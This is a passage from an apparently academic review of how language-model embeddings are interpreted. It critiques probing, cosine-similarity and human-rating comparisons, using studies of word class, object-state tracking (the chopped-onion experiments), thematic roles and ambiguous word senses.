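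The researchers also trained probes to recover the class after removing the direction that all nouns or all verbs share. The probes were 90% to 94% accurate for nouns and verbs and 80% to 84% accurate for subjects and objects, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the interaction contains class information. However, the probes received vectors of single occurrences, which still contained information specific to each sentence. A trace of "a" or "to" could have been enough to identify the class.

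In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class added up, so no combination had special properties. Networks with a nonlinear activation function nevertheless developed a detectable interaction between word and class in 45% of runs, compared with an expected false-alarm rate of 5%. The interaction was tiny, but it means that finding one in a model does not show that the language contained one.

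### Grammatical patterns that come from a word's neighbours

Vectors can reflect grammar even when no model has processed a sentence. In *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) built static vectors from a large sample of Wikipedia, using word counts in two cases and a method like word2vec in two others. They gave each word a separate vector for each of its dependency relations, the grammatical links between words in a sentence. For example, "bank" has one vector for compounds like "bank loan" and another for phrases like "on the bank".

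To remove the influence of word identity, they subtracted each word's average over all its relations. They then averaged what was left for each relation and measured how close the relations were to each other. This closeness had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.60 with similarity in the word classes of the linked words, but about −0.1 with similarity in the word classes of the words themselves. Relations therefore tended to be close if they connected words to similar kinds of neighbour.

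Part of this contrast follows from the method. Most words belong to the same class in most of their uses, so subtracting a word's average also removes most of the information about its own class. The vectors also record which neighbours a word has, so we would expect them to reflect the neighbours' classes. The study does not test contextual embeddings, so it does not show that similarities between them have the same origin.

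Counts of grammatical neighbours can be enough to tell a savings bank from a river bank. In all four sets of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "bank" in compounds were mostly words for finance and institutions, such as "mortgage" and "insurance". In phrases like "on the bank", they were words like "valley", "estuary" and "shore". The researchers picked such examples by hand and do not report how often the senses separate this well. If a contextual model separates the same occurrences, a researcher should check that it does better than these counts before crediting its processing of the sentence.

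## A control condition examined: does the embedding record that the onion was chopped?

The word "onion" has the same sense in "The chef will weigh the onion" and "The chef will chop the onion", but only the second event leaves the onion in pieces. If a model keeps track of what happens in a text, its vectors might reflect this difference. Davis and Altmann (2021), in *Finding Event Structure in Time*, looked for it in 50 long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of recurrent network that predates the transformer. The results from their control condition undermine one of the study's main conclusions.

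### Events as changes in objects

The experiments grew out of a theory of how people understand events. In *Events as intersecting object histories*, Altmann and Ekves (2019) argue that an event consists of objects changing over time. When a chef chops an onion, the onion, the knife and the chef all change, and the changes overlap in space and time. On this view, the mind needs to distinguish onions in general (a type) from one particular onion (a token), and that onion before the chopping from the same onion afterwards. It needs no separate representation of the action.

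Part of Altmann and Ekves's evidence comes from brain scans of people reading short texts. When the chef chopped an onion "and then" smelled the onion, brain areas that respond to conflicting information were more active than when the chef had only weighed it. They interpret this as competition between the whole and the chopped onion. The extra activity disappeared when the chef chopped one onion and smelled "another onion". This text served as a control condition because it still mentions chopping, but the onion the chef smells is whole.

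### One vector for everything read so far

Davis and Altmann trained 25 LSTM networks on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and 25 on about 100 million tokens of other web text, each from a different random start. Each network had two LSTM layers of 400 units. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a running state after each word. Learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps and how much new information it adds. These networks had no attention, so earlier words could affect later predictions only through this state.

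For each test sentence, they compared the second layer's vector after the last word with its vector after the bare phrase "an onion". They reasoned that this phrase leaves open what may happen to the onion next, such as washing, peeling or chopping. An event that changes the object rules out some of these possibilities, so a greater change should make the vector less similar to the one for "an onion".

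Their measure was the Pearson correlation between the two vectors, which does not correct for dominant coordinates. But every coordinate of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so none can reach the sizes found in transformers. A bigger problem is that the vector summarises the whole text so far, including the chef and the verb. The baseline phrase has an indefinite article and no chef or verb, and any of these differences can lower the similarity.

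### Weighing and blending a mango

The first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb, such as "The chef will weigh the mango" and "The chef will blend the mango". People had rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each event changes the object. Weighing the mango scored 1.83 and blending it scored 5.92. The networks' average similarity to "a mango" was 0.60 after weighing and 0.56 after blending. So the rating rises by 4.09 and the similarity falls by 0.04.

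Davis and Altmann computed both differences for every pair whose words the networks knew, which left 136 pairs for the Wikipedia networks and 140 for the web networks. The correlation between the two differences was −0.20 in both groups, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to −0.03. Larger rated changes tended to go with larger drops in similarity, but the ratings account for only about 4% of the variation (0.20² = 0.04).

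The verb itself is another possible explanation. Verbs that describe large changes may also be more specific, and a more specific verb may shift the network's state more, whatever happens to the object. The study's third experiment makes this plausible. Davis and Altmann measured how strongly a verb such as "shear" narrows down the next word, and found that after more constraining verbs, the network's state was less similar to its state at the sentence's subject. This relationship explained 2% to 5% of the variation, about as much as the ratings of change did in the first experiment.

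One of the human brain-imaging studies holds the verb constant. A girl stamps on an egg or on a penny, and only the egg changes much. To adapt this for the networks, a researcher could compare each object with its own baseline ("an egg", "a penny") and add sentences in which the girl only looks at it. If stamping, relative to looking, lowered the similarity more for the egg than for the penny, the verb alone could not explain the result.

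Another possible explanation is that the embeddings reflect which words are likely to come next. "With" or "into" may be more likely after "blend the mango" than after "weigh the mango". Davis and Altmann accept that likely continuations shape the embeddings, because they believe the networks learn about an object's state from texts that describe what can happen to it next. But "with" and "into" depend on the grammar of "blend" and need not reflect the mango's condition.

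A researcher could test whether the vectors contain more than these predictions. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this kind of control on sequences generated by artificial processes with hidden states. It compares how well linear probes recover beliefs about the hidden state with what next-token probabilities alone would explain. In one process, the beliefs and the next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so linear probing cannot distinguish them. The same control for the mango would test whether similarity still follows the ratings after accounting for differences in the predicted next words.

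Memorised phrases are unlikely to explain the result. In the Wikipedia training text, "chop the onion" appears once and "weigh the onion" never. Of all the verb–object combinations, 94% were absent from that text and 89% from the web text. The networks must have generalised from other uses of the words, but they could still have learned an effect of each verb that is the same for every object.

### The chopped onion and the other onion

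The second experiment keeps the chopping and varies what follows. Each of its 150 items begins with a sentence such as "The chef will chop the onion" and continues in one of four ways:

- "Then, she will weigh the onion" (a chopped onion)
- "First, she will weigh the onion" (the same onion, before the chopping)
- "Then, she will weigh another onion" (an onion that nobody has chopped)
- "First, she will weigh another onion" (also an onion that nobody has chopped)

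Davis and Altmann again compared the vector after the last word with the vector for "an onion". The table gives the average similarities, with the difference between "First" and "Then" added.

| Networks | Last phrase | Then | First | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | the onion | 0.530 | 0.535 | 0.005 |
| Wikipedia | another onion | 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.006 |
| Web | the onion | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.005 |
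| Web | another onion | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.005 |

For "the onion", the similarity was lower after "Then" than after "First", as the theory predicts. The difference is small but highly significant in both groups of networks. Davis and Altmann conclude that the networks were sensitive to the order of the events and to how that order affects the state of the onion. But the difference is just as large for "another onion", which is whole in both sentences.

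### Why the interaction tests the claim

Suppose that replacing "First" with "Then" lowers the similarity by a, whichever onion the sentence is about. Suppose also that replacing "the" with "another" raises it by d, and that a record of the chopping lowers it by a further c. Only "Then, she will weigh the onion" refers to a chopped onion, so c affects only that condition. If b is the similarity for "First" with "the onion", the four similarities are

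S(first, the) = b
S(then, the) = b − a − c
S(first, another) = b + d
S(then, another) = b + d − a

The difference between "First" and "Then" is a + c for "the onion" and a for "another onion". Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves c, the quantity the claim is about. This interaction between the adverb and the choice of onion is 0.005 − 0.006 = −0.001 for the Wikipedia networks and 0.005 − 0.005 = 0 for the web networks.

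The main effect of the adverb is the average of the two differences, a + c/2. A test on "the onion" alone measures a + c. Both quantities can be large and highly significant even if c is zero, so neither can show that the networks recorded the chopping. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) states the general rule that comparing two effects requires a statistical test of their difference. Of the 513 neuroscience articles it reviewed, 78 followed this rule and 79 instead compared the results of two separate tests.

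Davis and Altmann tested the interaction. In the Wikipedia networks, it was not significant across networks (p = 0.187), and there was no sign of it across items. In the web networks, it was significant across networks (p = 0.012) but not across items (p = 0.316), so there is no good reason to expect it with new sentences. The averages for the web networks show no interaction to three decimal places, so any effect there must be tiny.

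A nonsignificant interaction does not prove that c is zero. But the experiment could detect an adverb effect of about 0.005, and a chopping effect of that size would have roughly doubled the difference for "the onion". The calculation also assumes that the effects add together, although the "another onion" similarities are higher and correlations cannot exceed 1. Fisher's transformation, a standard adjustment for this limit, makes the problem worse, giving the Wikipedia networks a difference of about 0.007 for "the onion" and 0.012 for "another onion".

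The wording may have made the test harder than intended. The human studies used "But first", which clearly signals a step back in time. This test used "First" alone, which often introduces a list, so the networks may not have treated the weighing as the earlier event. In that case, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether they record changes of state.

### Definite and indefinite onions

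The largest effect in the table comes from changing "the" to "another". "Another onion" was about 0.17 closer to the baseline in the Wikipedia networks and 0.125 closer in the web networks, at least 25 times the effect of the adverb. Davis and Altmann take this as evidence that the networks treated the other onion as a new, more typical one.

However, "another onion" is indefinite, like the baseline phrase "an onion", while "the onion" is definite. "An" and "another" both introduce something new, so they occur in similar contexts, and the word just before "onion" probably strongly influences the vector. The shared spelling of "an" and "another" cannot be the cause, because the networks received each word as an arbitrary code. A researcher could repeat the comparison with "the onion" as the baseline. If the ranking reversed, the match in definiteness would be the more likely explanation.

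Even if a model did distinguish new objects from familiar ones, that would not show that it tracks their states. It could represent "another onion" as new without representing the first onion as chopped. *LIEDER* (2024) describes earlier research in which probes separated newly introduced entities from previously mentioned ones very well, although the models had difficulty locating the entities in the text.

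### Does the first onion persist in the vector?

Davis and Altmann noticed that the adverb had the same effect on "another onion". They speculated that, since the vector reflects the network's whole state, it may contain traces of both onions. After "Then", the first onion is still chopped, and its trace would make the vector less like "an onion". After "First", the story has gone back to a time before the chopping, so the network may suppress the chopped state.

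If they are right, the networks retain something about the chopping, but the same trace could explain the result for "the onion". The experiment would then show that the state contains information about a chopped onion, but not that the network links the chopping to the onion on the scales, which is the link c measures.

Changing the first verb would test the explanation. Suppose the chef peels a label off the onion or lifts it, and then weighs another onion. If the embedding records chopping, the difference between "Then" and "First" should shrink or disappear, but if the difference comes from the adverbs themselves, it should stay at about 0.005. Davis and Altmann left out verbs that cause little change because they expected no effect with them, which is why such verbs would be a useful control.

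They also checked informally whether the networks' predictions distinguished between two onions. A chef has a small onion and a big one, and chops the small one. The text breaks off after "Then, he chopped the", where the sensible next word is "big". Both groups of networks gave a higher probability to "small", the more recent word. The web networks also gave "banana" a higher probability than "big".

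GPT-2, a transformer, correctly preferred "big". But it still strongly preferred "big" when the chef had chopped "the small orange" instead, which left both onions whole. GPT-2 may therefore have been completing a contrast between "small" and "big" without tracking which onion the chef had chopped. The altered sentence is again a control condition, because it keeps the contrast but removes the reason for choosing the big onion.

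### Changing states in transformers

Davis and Altmann repeated the mango experiment with BERT-like models and GPT-2. They found correlations of −0.16 in the first layer of the BERT-like models and between −0.17 and −0.21 in six of GPT-2's 48 layers. They point out that none of these would remain significant after correcting for the number of layers tested.

A transformer also has less need for a running record, because it can attend directly to "chop" when a later question makes the onion's state relevant. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated whether transformers nevertheless update such a record as they process a text. Their texts describe the contents of seven numbered boxes and then list operations that add, remove or move objects. In one example, the peach starts in Box 1, someone adds a watch to that box and moves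 an apple into it, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the".

If the model keeps an up-to-date record of all the boxes, the vector at the final "the" might contain the location of every object. The researchers trained a "global" linear probe for each of 100 possible objects to identify which box, if any, contained it. They also trained "local" probes to identify only whether the object was in the box named in the question. Among objects mentioned in the text, the global probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

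The model might instead store each box's contents at earlier tokens, so the researchers also probed the box number in each operation. These probes were 88% accurate, but most objects are absent from any given box, so a probe can score well by nearly always predicting "absent". Only 13% of the objects that the probes placed in a box were there, and the probes found only 29% of the objects that each box did contain. At the final "the", these figures were 57% and 63%.

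Alternatively, the model might work through the operations in order, one layer after another. If so, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to recover in earlier layers, but they were not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models do not build up states step by step, either across the text or across layers. The models seem to gather the relevant information in parallel once the question is clear.

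This shortcut causes errors when two objects have the same name. The models appear to mark a removed object with a "remove tag" that is not tied to a particular box. In one test, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the pill from Box 0. When asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out its pill in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the tag from the vector for the removed pill corrected about three quarters of these errors, which is causal evidence that the models use the tag. As with the two onions, an event that affects one pill should leave the other unchanged.

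The probing results have limits. CodeLlama-13B listed a box's contents exactly right only 12.6% of the time after one operation on that box, with empty boxes excluded. Llama-3.1-70B was right 28.8% of the time with empty boxes included, and 91.3% when the prompt contained two worked examples. The probing used prompts without examples, so a better prompt or a stronger model might produce a more complete record. The record could also be spread over several tokens or take a form that linear probes cannot detect.

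In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, using stories in which people carry objects between rooms. From the vector at the end of each sentence, a linear probe identified the objects' locations only 42% of the time. A more elaborate decoder reached 98% by estimating where each person was and who held each object, carrying these estimates from sentence to sentence, and placing every held object with its holder. A version that treated each sentence separately reached only 46%, even with the same rule about holders. The vectors therefore seem to contain good information about what has just changed, while the decoder does much of the tracking.

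Recent models can also work out a state in writing before they act. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave Qwen3-8B a set of files and had background events switch their locks without telling it the new settings. When the model wrote out its reasoning, at most 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with 22.8% when it acted directly. When asked about a lock without reasoning first, it tended to give the outdated setting. An updated state may become available only during the reasoning, and a comparison of vectors from the original text would then miss it.

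A researcher repeating the onion experiment with a transformer would have to choose carefully where in the text to measure. At the end of "Then, she will weigh the onion", nothing yet requires the model to retrieve the onion's state. Adding "The onion is now" would make the state relevant, but it would also make words like "chopped" and "whole" likely continuations. A difference between the vectors could then reflect the predicted next word, so the researcher would also need to compare the vectors with the model's predictions.

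## Comparison with human judgments

Davis and Altmann evaluated their networks' vectors against people's ratings of object change. More often, researchers ask people how similar two words or sentences are, and check whether the pairs with higher ratings also have higher cosines. The ratings are a standard independent of the model. But the cosines can match the ratings even if the model does not represent the target property, and can fail to match them even if it does.

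### Correlating ratings with cosines

In a typical study, several people rate each pair on a numerical scale, and the researcher correlates their average ratings with the model's cosines. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applies this method to ambiguous words in pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". For each layer, it uses the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two vectors for "lamb" in a regression to predict how related people found the two uses. It reports R², the proportion of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 gives an R² of 0.36.

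People disagree with each other, so no measure can match everyone's ratings perfectly. Researchers often judge a measure against the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. They often report only the layer that matches the ratings best, which makes the agreement look a little better than it is, because the highest of 12 or more values is partly due to chance.

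The result also depends on what people rate. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) compares BERT's cosines with three collections of human ratings. The correlation was 0.59 for MEN, in which people rated how related two words are, and 0.54 for WordSim353, in which they rated association. It was 0.39 for SimLex, in which they rated similarity in a stricter sense, so that "happy" and "glad" score high but "old" and "new" score low. The collections contain different words, which may explain part of the gap. But we would expect this order if cosines mostly reflect shared contexts, because "old" and "new" occur in similar sentences.

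### Agreement from a common cause

Suppose people rate two sentences as more similar when they share a topic, and sentences that share a topic also have vectors with higher cosine similarity. The ratings will then correlate with the cosines even if the model represents nothing else that people take into account. If sharing a topic has a correlation of 0.8 with the cosines and 0.7 with the ratings, and nothing else links the cosines to the ratings, the expected correlation between the two is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

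A partial correlation corrects for this. If r_ch is the correlation between cosines and human ratings, and r_ct and r_ht are their correlations with topic, the partial correlation is

(r_ch − r_ct r_ht) / √((1 − r_ct²)(1 − r_ht²))

In the example, the correction reduces an observed correlation of 0.56 to 0, and one of 0.65 to about 0.21. It removes only what the researcher's measure of topic captures, so with a crude measure, part of the common cause's effect remains in the correlation.

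Two systems can agree because of a common cause, even if neither has learned anything. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows that two image-recognition networks with random weights can have similar patterns of similarity between their vectors. This happens because inputs that resemble each other get similar vectors in both networks, whatever the networks compute. After a correction for the similarity of the inputs, two random networks scored 0.43, compared with 0.72 for a pretrained network and a fine-tuned one.

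Whether a common cause matters depends on the property being studied. A shared topic may be part of the answer if a researcher only wants to know whether vectors reflect relatedness, but it is a rival explanation if the question is whether they reflect who did what to whom. A test of the second property needs sentences that keep the same topic and words but change the roles.

### Who saved whom

In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) used sentences of this kind to study thematic roles. The agent of an event is the one who acts, and the patient is the one acted on. The researchers wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly be the agent. They then made four versions of each:

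| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles as the base | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Opposite roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

The critical comparison is between the two versions that reuse the base sentence's nouns and verb. One, "The author was saved by the lawyer", puts the base sentence in the passive without changing its meaning. The other, "The author saved the lawyer", keeps the base sentence's structure but swaps who saved whom.

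Denning and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion. They took one vector per sentence, from a special token in BERT and from the full stop in the left-to-right models. They standardised each coordinate using a large sample of other sentences, so a few dominant coordinates are unlikely to explain the results.

In the last layer of all four models, the base sentence was closer to the active sentence with the opposite meaning than to the passive with the same meaning. The test statistics were z = 8.34 for BERT, 8.23 for GPT-2, 6.86 for Llama 2 and 7.28 for Persimmon (all p < 0.001). The highest possible z with 94 sets of sentences is about 8.4, so the pattern held for nearly every set in BERT and GPT-2. It also held in other layers and for averages of all the token vectors.

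The researchers also recruited 120 people, and 117 gave complete answers. Each person rated the similarity of one pair from each condition on a scale from 1 to 100, mixed with unrelated pairs to hide the study's purpose. People showed the reverse pattern, rating the passive with the same meaning as more similar to the base than the active sentence with the opposite meaning (t(458) = 9.27, p < 0.001). They rated that passive about as highly as "The attorney rescued the writer", and rated "The author saved the lawyer" no higher than the passive that changed the words, the structure and the roles.

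### Word overlap in the comparison

Denning and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap could explain the models' results. "The author saved the lawyer" has the same words as the base, and the passive adds "was" and "by". The synonym version, "The attorney rescued the writer", supports this explanation. It keeps the structure and the roles, but in every model it was further from the base than either critical sentence.

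The researchers reply that two small grammatical words should not matter so much to a system that robustly captures roles. This is a reasonable argument about how prominent roles are in the vectors, since roles that strongly shaped the vectors would outweigh "was" and "by". But the comparison does not measure how much the roles contribute, because the words, the structure and the roles do not vary independently.

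One could add "The lawyer was saved by the author", which has the same words as the other passive but the opposite roles. Comparing both passives with the base would keep the added words and the structure the same. But the new sentence mentions the lawyer first, as the base does, so the order of the nouns would bias the comparison towards the sentence with the opposite meaning. No single pair of structures removes every such clue, which is why the second experiment used twelve.

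### Twelve sentence structures

The sentences in the second experiment described someone giving something to someone else, as in "The man gave the woman the milk". They were active or passive, put the recipient before the object or after "to", and were either simple or cleft, as in "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each structure had two versions with opposite roles. There were 1,200 sentences, in 50 sets of 24. Pairs with the same roles could now share more words than pairs with opposite roles, fewer, or the same number.

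Denning and colleagues grouped the pairs by how many of the three grammatical features differed, and tested whether pairs with the same role or pairs with opposite roles had more similar vectors. The table shows which kind was more similar, with the z value where the difference was significant.

| Features that differ | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 | Persimmon | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opposite (17.05) | Opposite (11.05) | Opposite (6.69) | Opposite (6.58) | Not tested |
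| 1 | Neither | Same (5.06) | Same (3.52) | Same (4.70) | Same (6.25) |
| 2 | Neither | Opposite (2.78) | Neither | Neither | Same (7.90) |
| 3 | Neither | Opposite (4.46) | Neither | Neither | Same (t = 3.04) |

The top row is not a fair test of roles. Two sentences with opposite roles can have exactly the same structure, as in "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk". Two different sentences with the same roles always differ in structure, so they must emphasise different parts of the sentence even when no feature differs. The other rows are more informative. In three models, roles had some influence when one feature differed, but not when the structure changed more. People rated sentences with the same roles as more similar in every row tested.

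### Why low prominence is not absence

These cosines don't show whether the roles can be recovered from the embeddings. Suppose a sentence vector has 100 coordinates, each either 1 or −1. Reversing the roles flips one coordinate, while changing the sentence from active to passive flips ten others. The cosine with the reversed sentence is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, and the cosine with the passive is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.80. This model would give the same result as the first experiment, even though one of its coordinates always identifies the agent.

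Denning and colleagues therefore looked for role information that the cosines might miss. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted one vector from the other, took the absolute value of each coordinate, and trained a linear classifier on the results to predict whether the two sentences had the same roles. They trained it on pairs from ten of the structures and tested it on pairs from the remaining two, repeating this for every possible choice of two.

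Many classifiers did better than chance (50%), but most were less than 60% accurate. The best one used layer 5 of GPT-2, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was 63.6% to 73.8%. Its accuracy ranged from 33% to 100% depending on which structures were left out of the training data, and it was at or below chance in 36% of the tests. It had probably learned regularities of particular structures. Accuracy rose when the training data included all twelve structures, but then a classifier could partly succeed by memorising the templates.

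These results are weaker evidence against role information than they appear, because taking absolute differences can hide it. Let r stand for the roles and s for the structure, each either 1 or −1, and suppose a vector's two coordinates are r + s and r − s. Their sum is 2r, so a linear probe on a single sentence recovers the roles perfectly. But two sentences with the same roles and different structures have absolute differences of (2, 2), and so do two sentences with opposite roles and the same structure, so no classifier given only the absolute differences could tell these pairs apart. A probe could avoid this problem by predicting from one sentence's vector whether the man or the woman is the agent.

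The researchers found clearer evidence in BERT's attention heads, the parallel attention operations within each layer. For each of the 144 heads, they recorded the attention weights between a sentence's subject, verb and objects, and trained classifiers on them. The classifier for the best head, in layer 11, reached 79% accuracy on structures absent from its training data. Its accuracy hardly depended on the structure, at 80.1% when no grammatical feature differed and 78.4% when all three did. In this head, attention was stronger from the verb to the agent than from the verb to the patient, and stronger from the patient to the agent than from the agent to the patient.

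Denning and colleagues conclude that models can extract thematic roles but that the roles only weakly influence their hidden states. The attention result allows a stronger conclusion about where the information is, because a head computes its weights from the hidden states entering its layer. If the weights distinguish agents from patients across many structures, those hidden states must together contain enough information to do so. The hidden-state classifiers mainly used one summary vector per sentence, and the roles may be easier to recover from the nouns' vectors. The experiment did not test whether BERT uses this head's output to predict words.

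### When overall agreement hides errors

In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) compared models with human ratings and brain activity. They wrote 108 sentences in six families of 18. One family begins with "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add or replace words, and others swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The sentences form 5,778 pairs, of which 918 are within a family and share many words.

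After exclusions, 486 people rated pairs online on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty others read the sentences one at a time in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen related to brain activity. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the models with the ratings and with activity in brain regions that process language. They used rank correlations and controlled for differences in sentence length.

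They tested four approaches. The simplest averages static word vectors and ignores word order. Another uses transformers, and its result is an average over five models, most of which had extra training to represent whole sentences. A role-based method uses GPT-4 to label the parts of each sentence and then compares agents with agents, verbs with verbs and so on. The last method compares graphs of the sentences' meanings.

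| Method | Ratings, all pairs | Ratings, within families | Brain activity, within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.510 | 0.437 | −0.204 |
| Transformers | 0.564 | 0.661 | −0.045 |
| Role-based | 0.461 | 0.683 | 0.070 |
| Graphs | 0.416 | 0.533 | 0.047 |

Over all pairs, transformers agreed with the ratings best, but this is little evidence of whether they capture roles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.484 for pairs within families and 0.072 for other pairs, and this difference accounts for about 72% of the variation in the ratings. If people had rated every pair within a family above all the others, a measure that gives 1 to pairs within families and 0 to the rest would have a rank correlation with the ratings of about 0.63. That is higher than the transformers' 0.564, although the measure contains no information about who brought what to whom.

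Within families, the transformers' correlation rose to 0.661 while that of the word averages fell, so the transformers capture something about these sentences that an average of word vectors misses. But a plot of the individual pairs shows that OpenAI's embeddings consistently gave sentences with swapped roles higher similarities than people did, while the role-based method gave them lower ones. The correlation of 0.661 does not show this error on the pairs that test for roles, so researchers should report those pairs separately.

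### Brain activity as a second human standard

The brain data show the same contrast between easy and difficult pairs. Over all pairs, every method correlated positively with brain activity, and the transformers' correlation was only 0.001 higher than the word averages'. Within families, the transformers' correlation was slightly negative. Pairs with swapped roles share most of their words, so their vectors are close, but they produced relatively different brain activity, which reverses part of the ranking.

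DefSent, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on about 100,000 words paired with their dictionary definitions, was the only exception among the transformers and static embeddings. Its correlation within families was positive, but became negative when Fodor and colleagues also controlled for similarity in the activity of visual areas. DefSent's advantage may therefore come from sentence length or other visual features of the sentences on the screen.

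In Llama 3, which was not among the five averaged models, correlations were slightly positive in layers 2 and 3 and negative in later layers. The similarities in the earliest layers seemed to follow sentence length and appearance, so choosing the best layer without controlling for these could have given a misleadingly positive result.

Within families, people's own similarity ratings matched brain activity no better than chance. Their correlation was close to zero, higher than the transformers' negative correlations but lower than the role-based method's. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the rating and scanning tasks differed too much. The raters compared many similar pairs side by side, while the people in the scanner read single sentences. If two human measures can disagree this much, a mismatch with one of them, such as the transformers' negative correlations, is not enough to show that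 a model lacks human-like meaning.

### Ambiguous words and the senses

In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) tested whether people use information about physical experience that cosine similarities between embeddings don't capture. People read 112 ambiguous words, each in four short sentences, and rated how strongly the word evoked each of six senses, as well as actions with each of five body parts. For example, "market" scored higher on vision in "fish market" and "flea market" than in "housing market" and "stock market".

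At least ten people rated each sentence for the senses and at least ten for the actions, which gave every use of a word a profile of 11 numbers. The researchers computed the cosine distance between the profiles for all 672 pairs of uses. These distances had a correlation of −0.53 with earlier ratings of how related the uses were, so they explained about 28% of the variation in those ratings.

Trott and Bergen then computed the distances between the word's contextual embeddings in 12 models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They chose models that use context on both sides of a word because the word that settled the meaning often came after the ambiguous one. In seven of the models, the cosine distance at the best layer predicted relatedness better than the distance between sensorimotor profiles did. In all 12, the two distances together predicted relatedness better than either alone,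 even after a penalty for the extra predictor. The ratings therefore reflect something related to physical experience that the models' cosines do not capture.

The embeddings may still contain this information, but not prominently. Language models can also produce some of it when asked. GPT-4's ratings of the senses and actions correlated with the human ratings at 0.45 to 0.75, although the researchers did not test GPT-4's embeddings. The two sets of human ratings may also share influences unrelated to the senses, such as how easily people noticed that a word had changed its meaning.

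Trott and Bergen controlled for local context. "Furry bat" and "wooden bat" might have different profiles simply because "furry" and "wooden" do, so they compared the profiles of those two words on their own, using an existing set of ratings. Even with this control, the profiles of "bat" in context improved the prediction of relatedness. The same control would be valuable for embeddings, because the vector for "bat" can contain information from "furry" or "wooden" without the model representing which kind of bat it is.

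An earlier study, *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words* (DeLong, Trott and Kutas, 2022), found much weaker agreement. It used sentences that refer back to an ambiguous word in another sense, such as "The player swung a bat and the vampire was bit by one". People rated how similar the two meanings were, and each person's ratings correlated on average at 0.83 with the mean of the others'. Cosine distances in BERT's best layer correlated with the ratings at only −0.23, which explains about 5% of the variation.

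But these distances compare the vector for "bat" with the vector for "one". The two words differ in form, frequency and position, and BERT would have to connect "one" with "bat" before their vectors could reflect the two senses. The improbability BERT assigned to "one" correlated somewhat better with the ratings, at −0.35. The low agreement for cosines may therefore come as much from the choice of vectors as from how BERT represents the senses.

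### A rating is the result of a task

When people rate similarity, their instructions influence which similarities count. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of "apple", "orange" and "android". "Apple" belongs with "orange" if the topic is fruit, but with "android" if the topic is operating systems. A person can infer the topic from the three words together. A model that processes each word separately can't infer it this way, and its vectors have only one cosine for each pair.

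Instructions to raters can also give human ratings and embedding similarity a common cause. DeLong and colleagues told people to consider, among other things, whether the two meanings could appear in similar contexts. This criterion is close to the distributional hypothesis, so the question itself would partly explain any agreement with a model trained on contexts. Fodor and colleagues asked people to consider the meanings of the individual words as well as the overall idea, so the ratings mix word overlap with sentence meaning.

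For this reason, Denning and colleagues decline to compare their human and model results directly. It would be a closer comparison to give a model the same task as the raters. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.838 within families, higher than any of the embedding methods. The comparison would be cleaner if the ratings and the embeddings came from the same model. Still, a language model could rate sentence pairs well even if the cosines between its embeddings barely reflect roles, because it can compare two sentences when both are in its input.

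A model may also represent a property differently from people. Denning and colleagues suggest that hidden states could distinguish "the one who pulls" from "the one pulled", and "the rescuer" from "the rescued", without a common direction for all agents. The vectors would then contain the roles in each event, but a classifier that has to generalise across verbs might not find them.

Different similarity patterns don't necessarily mean that two systems compute different things, as with the small networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) finds that similarity patterns can depend on choices that don't affect performance, even after correcting for the similarity of the inputs.

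Features that people ignore can also lower the agreement. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) points out that standard representational similarity analysis computes distances from all the features supplied, including those unrelated to the response. A researcher can instead learn a weight for each coordinate from some of the rated pairs and test the weighted similarity on other pairs with new words and structures. If the agreement improves, the embeddings contain information that the ordinary cosine obscures. But the weighted measure is a kind of probe, so its success does not show that the information is prominent in the embeddings.

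## Comparison with the model's own predictions

A mismatch between people's ratings and a model's cosines may only mean that people and the model process the sentences differently. Comparing the vectors with the same model's predictions avoids this problem. If a model predicts very different words after two uses of "bank", but the two vectors have a cosine near 1, then the cosine does not reflect a difference that affects the model's output.

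### Probabilities, answers and interventions

The behaviour closest to a model's training is the probability it gives to the next word. Researchers often convert this probability into surprisal, which is higher for less expected words:

S(w | c) = −log₂ p(w | c)

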